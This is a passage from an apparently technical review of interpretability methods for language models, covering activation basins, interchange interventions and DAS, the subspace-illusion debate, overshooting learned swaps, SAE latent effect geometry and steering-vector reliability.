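Plateaus could also arise for two reasons other than suppressing interference, neither of which requires superposition. In the discussion of the 2024 report, one commenter argued that any model that performs well should have plateaus around real activations. Similar prompts produce slightly different activations but often need the same answer, so small differences should not matter much. Also, if the model reads information along particular directions, a random push will be nearly perpendicular to most of them and have little effect.

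Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether the model used superposition. He replied that the commenter had explained why stability would be useful, but not how the network achieves it. When he perturbed a late layer instead of an early one, the difference between random directions and directions towards real activations disappeared, which suggests that the layers in between produce it.

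In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a broader account of how this might work. They moved activations around circles and measured how quickly the output of several later layers changed at each angle. Real activations lay in basins, where the output changed slowly. A barrier of rapid change usually separated two real activations, while two artificial ones generally shared a basin. Llama had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text, and the English one was the largest.

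On this account, a plateau ends when a push carries the activation out of its basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by setting the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the slowest-changing point of the next basin. They steered English text towards Chinese and counted how often the model's top choice was still a non-Chinese token. On Wikipedia, this happened 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the rates were 6.6% and 8.2%. The improvements are modest, but they suggest that the basins affect what the model writes.

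Basins would also explain the contrastive study's result without assuming that its directions are features. The direction from English to Mandarin points from one region of real activations to another, so it should reach a boundary quickly, whether it represents one feature or many. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect broad basins instead of error correction, but argue that exponents above 2 would still show that the network responds differently to the candidate directions than to the baselines.

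### From a strong response to a feature

Even a reliable test for important directions would not show what each one does. A response curve, like any measure of causal importance, records how large a change is but not what changed. Different directions can also produce similar behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors, found with an extension of Mack and Turner's method, that all make a model write code.

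Searching for the directions with the highest exponents would require no labelled prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in unpublished preliminary experiments and found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature, but not sufficient.

In an online discussion of this research programme, one sceptic expected perturbation methods to find useful signals that do not correspond one-to-one with a model's true features. The sceptic also doubted that true features must exist in activation space, and suggested that leftovers from earlier in training might obscure any ideal set of features. The programme's side replied that no network will be perfectly clean, and that nobody yet knows how much this matters.

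## Swapping a feature's value between inputs

Interchange interventions can test what a direction does, as well as whether it affects the network's output, because the researcher has to predict the new output before making the swap.

### From a hypothesis to a prediction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two. The researcher writes this hypothesis as a small causal model with a high-level variable, S = a + b, and an output, S + c. The test has four steps:

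1. Choose a candidate for S, such as a subspace of the activations at one layer and token position.
2. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the candidate's value.
3. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but give the candidate the recorded value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. S becomes 9 and c stays at 3, so the predicted output is 12.

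Without the swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source. If the candidate carried only a, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it carried all three numbers, the swap would give 15. An output of 12 is therefore evidence that the candidate carries S and nothing about c.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of input pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction. Researchers usually count a match when the network's most likely token is the predicted one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats IIA as a measure of how faithfully the causal model describes the network.

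For SAE latents, the swapped value was the one that the encoder computes. For a plain direction v of length 1, it is the projection of the activation onto v. Swapping from a source activation s into a base activation h then gives

h′ = h + (v · s − v · h) v

A subspace with several perpendicular directions adds one such term for each direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns the subspace from the swaps. It starts with random directions and performs the swap on many training pairs. After each swap, it computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the predicted token. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to lower this loss while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs.

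Unlike an SAE's objective, the DAS objective depends only on the effects of interventions. DAS therefore comes close to finding a feature by its interventional profile, although it uses only a small part of that profile (one kind of intervention, one task and one readout). The researcher also has to choose the layer and token at which to intervene. *HyperDAS* (2025) points out that existing methods require an exhaustive search over layers and tokens, and aims to automate the choice with a second network.

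### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Many tests are less demanding than the addition example, because the predicted answer is the one that belongs to the source. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) uses the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". If a swap makes the model answer "Asia", the swapped subspace might carry only the continent, or it might carry everything the model knows about the city, since replacing Paris with Tokyo altogether would give the same answer.

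The benchmark therefore repeats the swap on prompts about other attributes. After "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French", not "Japanese". Huang and colleagues compute three scores for each attribute:

- **Cause:** the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value.
- **Iso:** the share of swaps that leave another attribute at its base value, averaged over all the other attributes.
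- **Disentangle:** the average of Cause and Iso.

A subspace that changes the continent in 90% of swaps but preserves other attributes in only 40% would have a Disentangle score of 65%.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, swapping activations in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives each method's best Disentangle score over the layers, on entities or prompt templates not used in training.

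| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace that a probe reads | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected neurons, trained for both Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, trained for both Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

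An intervention that did nothing would get a Disentangle score of about 50%, higher than the SAE's, because it would score about 0 on Cause and, on prompts that the model answers correctly, 100% on Iso. The SAE had 16,384 latents, which is small by later standards. Swapping its latents also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors could change the answers. The ranking comes from a 2024 test of one model and does not show how current SAEs would perform.

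The standard DAS objective rewards only Cause, and the features it found often had side effects. For example, swapping the continent feature also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Adding the Iso objective removed most of these effects but could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that used labels in training had difficulty with these pairs. The model may represent such attributes together, or separating them may require a subspace spread over several tokens or layers, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

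Later work has moved beyond plain subspaces. MIB accepts neurons, directions, SAE latents and nonlinear features as candidates for a high-level variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, methods that used nonlinear functions to find the variable improved substantially on earlier ones. More flexible methods need more careful checks, because an unrestricted mapping can make almost any hypothesis pass.

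### A direction that should not work

Researchers like interchange interventions partly because each one sets a feature to a value it takes on some real input. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The coordinate h₃ carries x to the output. The coordinate h₁ is causally disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is dormant because it is zero on every input.

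Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Part swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 works perfectly, although neither h₁ nor h₂ does anything when swapped alone. The projections onto v are 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, so the swap adds (4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0). The difference between the inputs comes entirely from h₁, but because v also points along h₂, the swap writes half of that difference into h₂, which the output reads with a weight of 2. For any base x and source x′, the new activation is

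((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. IIA would be 100%, the same as for h₃. The value along v is one that the source really produces, but the activation as a whole is unlike any that the network computes, since h₂ is no longer zero.

The two directions therefore have identical profiles if a researcher measures only swaps. Steering distinguishes them, since adding 1 along h₃ raises the output by 1, while adding 1 along v raises it by √2. But that difference doesn't show which one the network uses.

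In this example, it is debatable whether h₃ has a better claim than v. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates can reverse the roles. One rotation gives the perpendicular axes v, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The network's activations vary along (1, −1, 2)/√6, but this variation doesn't affect the output. They never vary along (−1, 1, 1)/√3, though the output would change if they did. In these coordinates, v is the only axis that carries the number to the output. Calling v an illusion requires a reason to prefer the original coordinates, and in a real network that reason has to come from the architecture or from what else is known about the components.

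### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small. They used the task from the discussion of backup heads, in which the prompt mentions John twice and Mary once and the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name movers in later layers read it. Replacing this signal with the one from a prompt that has the names in the opposite order should make the name movers copy "John" instead.

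The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the activations of the 3,072 neurons in layer 8's MLP. The earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original logit difference. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

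| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the rest of the direction | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on anything later. Much of the learned MLP direction lay in these dimensions, and removing that part cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping the values of all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. As in the toy network, the effect depended on combining a part in these dimensions, which varies between inputs, with a part that can influence the output but hardly varies.

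The direction in the residual stream did not depend on such a combination. The later attention heads together read the whole residual stream, so the researchers counted as unread any part of the direction that three name movers don't use to compute where to attend. Removing that part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the heads known to produce the signal wrote to it. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network uses, even though its training objective doesn't distinguish such a direction from one that opens a dormant pathway.

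The pathway also worked on new names and sentence templates, so testing on those did not expose the MLP direction. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input contains the signal, so some of the MLP's neurons will vary with that signal, and its output matrix can write to almost any direction that later components read.

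They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping a single direction in an MLP could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's unread part, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Some methods for editing facts make an almost equivalent change to the weights, which would explain why earlier researchers had successfully edited facts in layers that did not seem to store them. Someone who only wants to change the answer need not care whether the pathway was dormant, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

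### What the two sides dispute

The evidence from GPT-2 could also mean that two subspaces of an MLP both carry the signal but have opposite effects, so that swapping the whole MLP changes nothing. The toy network contains such a pair. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the output from 1 to 5, and swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 moves it from 1 to −3. Swapping along both directions leaves the output at 1 because the changes of 4 and −4 cancel.

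Makelov and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unlikely because almost exact cancellation should be rare, illusory directions exist even with random MLP weights, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task. The argument about random weights is the strongest, since it shows that such a direction can exist without any learned computation in the MLP. But it doesn't prove that a particular trained MLP has no cancelling features, and the counterweights found in other models show that partial cancellation does occur.

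Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the definition in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces, though they credit the examples with advancing the field. Atticus Geiger, who co-developed DAS, is also an author of the later version of the illusion paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

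Both sides can agree that the swap changes the output, but they disagree about whether an effect that depends on a normally inactive pathway is evidence of how the network represents the variable. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure, meaning a real capacity of the network that ordinary inputs may not reveal. That description is reasonable if the goal is to learn what the network could do, but it does not support the claim that the network uses the direction when it answers ordinary prompts.

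### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, even the well-supported direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). This is odd if the size of an effect measures how much the network relies on a subspace. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this happens and show that it is common.

They compare each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. The whole swap involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed on the source. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output. If the effects are approximately linear, then

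effect of swapping the whole activation = w · Δ

effect of swapping along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of swapping values along each direction in any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

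Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation, or just the first coordinate, raises the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), moves the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The second coordinate is the same on both inputs, so its movement comes from the choice of direction. Swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21, because it moves the second coordinate the opposite way. If w were (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole activation would have no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and the new w would have an effect of ½, as in the subspace illusion.

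If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and θ is less than 90°, the largest effect that a single direction can have is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole swap. At the last layer, for tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° between the average change and the direction that determines the answer. At this angle, the best direction would have 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

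Whether training finds such a direction depends on the objective. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted token, even after the swap has had the full effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared-error objective, which penalises both overshooting and undershooting that full effect. They call the full effect T and measure it as a change in the log odds between the two answers.

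The experiments trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks drawn from a pool of 90. At the final position in the last layer, swapping the whole activation has exactly the effect T. Some single direction could reliably exceed T in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and cross-entropy DAS did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times T, depending on the model. Training with the squared-error objective from the same random directions typically gave an effect within about 3% of T, so the excess comes mostly from the cross-entropy objective.

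Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the swaps earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of model, task, layer and position in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though the whole swap had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but a tenth were above 0.43 T.

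One of their prompts is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the model's verdict by 0.09 T, while swapping along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. Most of the difference arose because the learned direction made the last word attend more to "cherished", which gave the edited activation more influence on the answer. When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole swaps.

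Swapping along a direction can have a larger effect than whole swaps even if the direction wasn't trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz also computed the average difference between the activations of two classes of input, and the average gradient. Swapping along either one had about 0.9 times the summed effect of whole swaps, but swapping along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. DAS with cross-entropy tends towards such combinations because its objective rewards them.

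These results affect published comparisons of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, gave DAS a median of two to three times the score of a whole swap. A mistake in the benchmark's released code affected 19 of its 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored above the whole swap in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS's first place on this measure is therefore weak evidence that it located the variables better.

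Overshooting doesn't always show up in IIA. If the whole swap and the learned swap both produce the predicted token every time, both have an IIA of 100%, even if the learned swap moves the logits much further. If the whole swap sometimes fails, overshooting can raise the learned swap's IIA. At more than half of the earlier sites where DAS had an excess, it also had a significantly higher IIA than the whole swap, with medians of 33% for DAS and 16% for the whole swap.

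### A check for learned swaps

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect alongside a whole swap:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same site. Because it may matter only in combination with another position, also measure what it adds when swapped together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use whichever effect is larger on the training pairs, and report its uncertainty.
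2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, do not count the excess as further evidence that the network uses the site.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site at all.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five model runs per pair of inputs and needs no gradients. For "cherished", the reference is 0.10 T and the ratio is 8.5, so most of the learned effect is not evidence of what the network does there.

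The check measures the size of an effect and doesn't establish that the direction is the right one. A ratio above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for an illusion. In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole swap, a ratio of 1, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a ratio above 1, so it would fail, even though other evidence supports it.

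A low reference can also be misleading. If two features at the same site cancel, a whole swap would have no effect, even if the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. This is a good answer to whether the site affects the output, but a researcher who wants to know which features the site contains still needs to separate them. The reference also misses effects that require three or more parts of the sentence together.

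The linear theory is less reliable in layers before the last. There it only partly predicts which sites have a large excess, and it gives no upper bound on the excess. The experiments on these earlier layers used single directions, mostly small models, and no chat models. The measurements are of swaps, so the numbers may not apply to steering or ablation.

### Existing computation or a new pathway

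A swap reveals an existing computation if the part of the activation that differs between the inputs is also the part that later components read. On present evidence, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 meets this condition. Known components write to it and read from it, and its effect survives when the researchers remove the part that later components don't read. The MLP direction fails because its effect mostly disappears under the same test. Cause and Iso scores cannot replace this evidence, because they measure only the outputs, and a new pathway could also produce the right outputs.

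Swapping a whole activation is safer than swapping part of it, because it cannot redirect variation from an unread direction into a dormant one at the same site. It is also less specific, because it cannot show which part of the activation carries the variable. Whole swaps can still create combinations of activations that never occur naturally, since the rest of the network still processes the base input. In Pythia-410m, swapping the activations at two words of a movie review changed the verdict by about 120% of T, more than replacing the whole review did.

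When a direction works only if swapped alone, it is often unclear from the evidence whether it reflects a new pathway or two existing features that cancel. Looking for ordinary inputs that activate the supposedly dormant part could help. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such inputs exist for the pathways they found. If they do, the swap has revealed something the network can do without an edit, on inputs the original prompts did not cover.

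## Whether one feature has the same effect in every context

An interventional profile can identify a feature only if the effects it records follow a pattern that holds in new contexts. The simplest pattern would be a logit change that varies in size but always has the same direction. Researchers assume something like this when they label a latent with a list of promoted tokens or use it to steer the model on every prompt. Hoang and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it holds for very few latents.

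### How one edit can have different effects

Removing latent i always moves the activation in the direction −dᵢ, but the direction of the resulting logit change can vary with the prompt. This is because later layers are nonlinear and process the edit together with the rest of the prompt. If the rest of the network multiplied the activation by one fixed matrix, the logit change would always point the same way.

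Suppose a latent has the value g = 1 whenever the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Two later neurons compute ReLU(g + a − 1) and ReLU(g + b − 1), where a is 1 if the word to copy is "apple", b is 1 if it is "car", and each is otherwise 0. The first neuron adds its value to the logit of "apple", and the second to the logit of "car". Setting g to 0 changes the two logits by (−1, 0) on an "apple" prompt and by (0, −1) on a "car" prompt. These effects are perpendicular, although the edit is identical and the latent has the same function on both prompts.

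Hoang and colleagues describe this difference with terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer refers to where data is stored. A value-like latent is tied to the same information in every context. A Paris latent, for example, might matter in the same way whether the prompt is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like latent supports the same operation, such as copying, in every context, but the content comes from the prompt.

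### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang and colleagues' method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), looks for patterns in a latent's effect cloud, the logit changes from removing it in different contexts. FEGA uses at most 64 contexts per latent. It rescales each logit change to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. For n rescaled effects v₁, …, vₙ, the mean pairwise similarity is

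C = (‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The formula works because the squared length of the sum expands into the dot products of each vector with every other, plus n dot products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1.

The vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.787. The formula gives the same result, since the vectors add up to (2.4, 1.4), whose squared length is 7.72, and (7.72 − 3)/6 = 0.787. FEGA labels a latent as having a single direction only if it scores at least 0.80, so a latent with these vectors would fall just short.

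A low score can have several causes. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a score of −⅓, although they all lie on one line, while three perpendicular vectors have a score of 0. FEGA therefore tests for a series of patterns and assigns the first one that fits:

| Label | Pattern in the effects |
|---|---|
| Single direction ("directed ray") | They nearly all point the same way |
| Axis | They lie along one line, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
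| Directional mixture | They form two to four tight groups, each with its own direction |
| Low-dimensional subspace | Two, three, four or eight dimensions contain nearly all of them |
| Low-dimensional residual | They share an average direction, and their deviations from it need only a few dimensions |
| Diffuse | None of the above fits, and they spread over many dimensions |
| Undefined | They meet neither the criteria for a pattern nor those for "diffuse" |

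Latents with fewer than eight usable contexts get no geometric label at all.

### Results for operations and facts

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents. The first uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like the SAE described earlier. The second, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the highest latent values. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

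Four of the five tasks supply the answer, or the rule for finding it, in the prompt:

- **Copying:** a sequence of random words repeats, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Trigger words:** the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the right label.
- **Fictional rules:** the model completes rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
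- **Translation:** the prompt gives a few translated words and then a new word to translate. This is a mixed case, because the model also has to know the translation.

For each of these tasks, Hoang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They selected latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of the prompts and met a similar requirement within most groups of related prompts. For the fifth task, they used RAVEL's city–country swaps to select latents tied to factual attributes.

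| Label | Operations, all SAEs | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Axis or directional mixture | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Other low-dimensional patterns | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The 239 latents come from 12 sets, one for each combination of the four tasks and three SAEs, so latents that recur across tasks count more than once. In the TopK SAE, for example, four of the five copying latents were also among the nine trigger-word latents. None of the latents selected for the four tasks was selected for facts.

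In the ablation test described earlier, removing those nine trigger-word latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. FEGA labelled five of them undefined, three diffuse and one low-dimensional. A group of latents can therefore be crucial to a task even if none of them has a consistent output direction. In all 12 sets, removing the selected latents did more damage than removing control latents of similar frequency and strength, although the difference was sometimes small. For copying with the ReLU SAE, accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

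Single directions were rare in both groups. The main difference was that FEGA found other low-dimensional patterns for 14 to 36% of the factual latents but only about 1% of the others. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a fact might have several output directions because removing a France latent, for example, could raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and of words related to another language in a different prompt.

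The way the latents were selected may explain part of this difference. Latents in the first group had to be active on prompts with many different answers, which gave their effects more opportunity to vary. A factual latent could be active for only a few cities. The number of contexts also matters. Eight vectors span at most eight dimensions, so a factual latent with only eight usable contexts could count as low-dimensional even if its effects were unrelated.

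### What the labels leave out

"Undefined" is the most common label in every column of the table, and it means only that the effects fit none of FEGA's criteria. There was too little evidence to label another 5,185 of the 12,900 latents selected for facts in the ReLU SAE, and about half of the latents selected for facts in the other two SAEs. Hoang and colleagues chose the thresholds and describe them as reporting rules, not universal constants. They also tested only one model, one layer and highly structured prompts.

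Removing a latent can have a consistent effect on the token that matters even when its effects on the whole vocabulary differ between contexts. Suppose that removing it always lowers that token's logit by 2 and also changes each of the model's 256,000 logits by about 0.01, with unrelated signs in different contexts. The small changes have a combined length of about 5, compared with 2 for the large one. The cosine similarity between the effects in two contexts is therefore only about 4/(4 + 25.6) = 0.14.

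Some latents have a predictable effect on the logit of one token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that are active on only one vocabulary item. Across six models and three families of SAEs, removing such a latent lowered the logit of its token in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested. This result concerns only that token, so it gives little evidence about whether the rest of the effect was consistent.

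### Steering the same way on different prompts

Earlier research had found that steering along a fixed direction can promote a behaviour on some prompts and suppress it on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a target behaviour. They built each steering vector by averaging the difference between the activations for the two answers, and measured how steering changed the gap between the answers' logits. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs away from the target behaviour.

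Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all samples across 36 datasets, with rates from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within a dataset pointed in similar directions. If half of the differences are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), for instance, the steering vector is their average, (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of them. They tested only Llama2-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions.

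Both studies measured the effect on each question's own target answer, so the reversals did not arise merely because different prompts called for different words. But these vectors are averages that may mix several features, so their unreliability does not show that a single feature has inconsistent effects.

### Several features or one operation

A latent with inconsistent effects may combine several features, much as a polysemantic neuron does. If it combined only a few, its effects might form separate groups, but FEGA found directional mixtures in 12 of the 10,632 factual latents with enough contexts and in none of the 239 others. This is some evidence against combinations of only a few features, though a latent that combined many could still look diffuse.

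Alternatively, the latent may have one stable role that no fixed output direction can express, like the copying latent in the example. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a single vector can trigger an operation. They gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, and identified attention heads that carried information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages to get a function vector. On prompts without examples, adding the vector to an early-middle layer of GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. They counted only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so the vector triggered an ability the model already had.

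Adding the same antonym vector makes the model produce different words for different inputs. The vector's effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers nonlinear computation in the layers after the one where it is added. They also found that the words a function vector promotes are not enough to reconstruct it.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. Even vectors with a steering accuracy above 90% produced incoherent lists of tokens when projected onto the vocabulary. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers. The incoherent lists are weak evidence for this, because the vectors worked best in early layers, where vocabulary projection is least reliable.

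Other evidence suggests that function vectors are less abstract than this. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test that kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to the original label. In Qwen, three comparison directions of the same length had effects at least as large as the correct function vector's. Function vectors show that a fixed direction can trigger an operation, but they do not show that Hoang and colleagues' latents do so.

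### Measuring the effect on the task

A readout that changes with the prompt can test the operation reading. In the copying example, the logit of the word to be copied falls by 1 on both prompts when the latent is removed, even though the two vocabulary-wide effects are perpendicular. A latent that supports one operation should have regular effects on such a readout. Hoang and colleagues' ablation results fit this prediction for groups of latents but do not show that each latent meets it.

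Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, measured effects by translation quality, which makes them comparable between languages that share few words. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 22 latents that were frequently active in four translation settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese, and whose removal changed the model's hidden state almost entirely along one direction. They doubled or removed each latent and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

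Only one of the 22 had a clear and consistent effect. Doubling it improved translations by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 tested combinations of source, target and prompt language, and removing it made them worse in all 23. This is good evidence that it has a stable role in starting a translation, although the words it helps produce differ completely. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects on quality, so a consistent change inside the network does not guarantee a consistent effect on the task.

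Gemma 3 4B gave a similar but less clear result. Again 22 latents passed the selection, and one had the expected effects in 22 of the 23 combinations. Six others had the expected signs in all four of the original settings, but their effects were generally smaller. Whether the model has one translation latent or several therefore depends partly on how large an effect one requires.

Effects on a task can vary more than this. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) removed latents associated with stereotypes and measured the change in bias. Depending on the SAEs, only 6 to 18% of the latents they tested met their criterion for stable effects across languages, and none had stable effects across social categories such as age and disability. The second result is less surprising, because they had selected each latent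 for its response to stereotypes in a particular category.

Of these cases, the translation latent in Gemma 2 gives the strongest reason to identify a feature by the operation it performs. For most of the diffuse latents, nobody has yet found a readout on which their effects are regular, so they could still be combinations of features. Hoang and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis at successive layers, because an effect may be simple near the layer where the latent acts and become diffuse only as it propagates to the logits.

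## Whether different directions can have the same effects

According to the causal-role argument, two latents with different decoder directions could be the same feature if the network responds to both in the same way. This possibility depends on whether some directions have no effect on the later layers.

### Directions with no first-order effect

If the readout consists of many outputs, such as one logit per token, their gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. It has one row for each output and one column for each coordinate of the activation, and it varies with the context. Writing J_c for the Jacobian in context c, the effect of adding v with a small strength a is

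E(c, a) ≈ a J_c v

The null space of J_c is the set of all vectors n for which J_c n = 0. Adding one of these vectors to v leaves the first-order effect unchanged:

J_c (v + n) = J_c v + J_c n = J_c v

The null space of J_c has d − r dimensions, where d is the dimension of the activation space and r is the rank of J_c, which is the number of independent directions that affect the outputs.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the readout is a single number. In context 1 the readout depends only on the first coordinate, so the Jacobian is (1, 0, 0). In context 2 it depends only on the second, so the Jacobian is (0, 1, 0). Three directions then have these effects per unit of strength:

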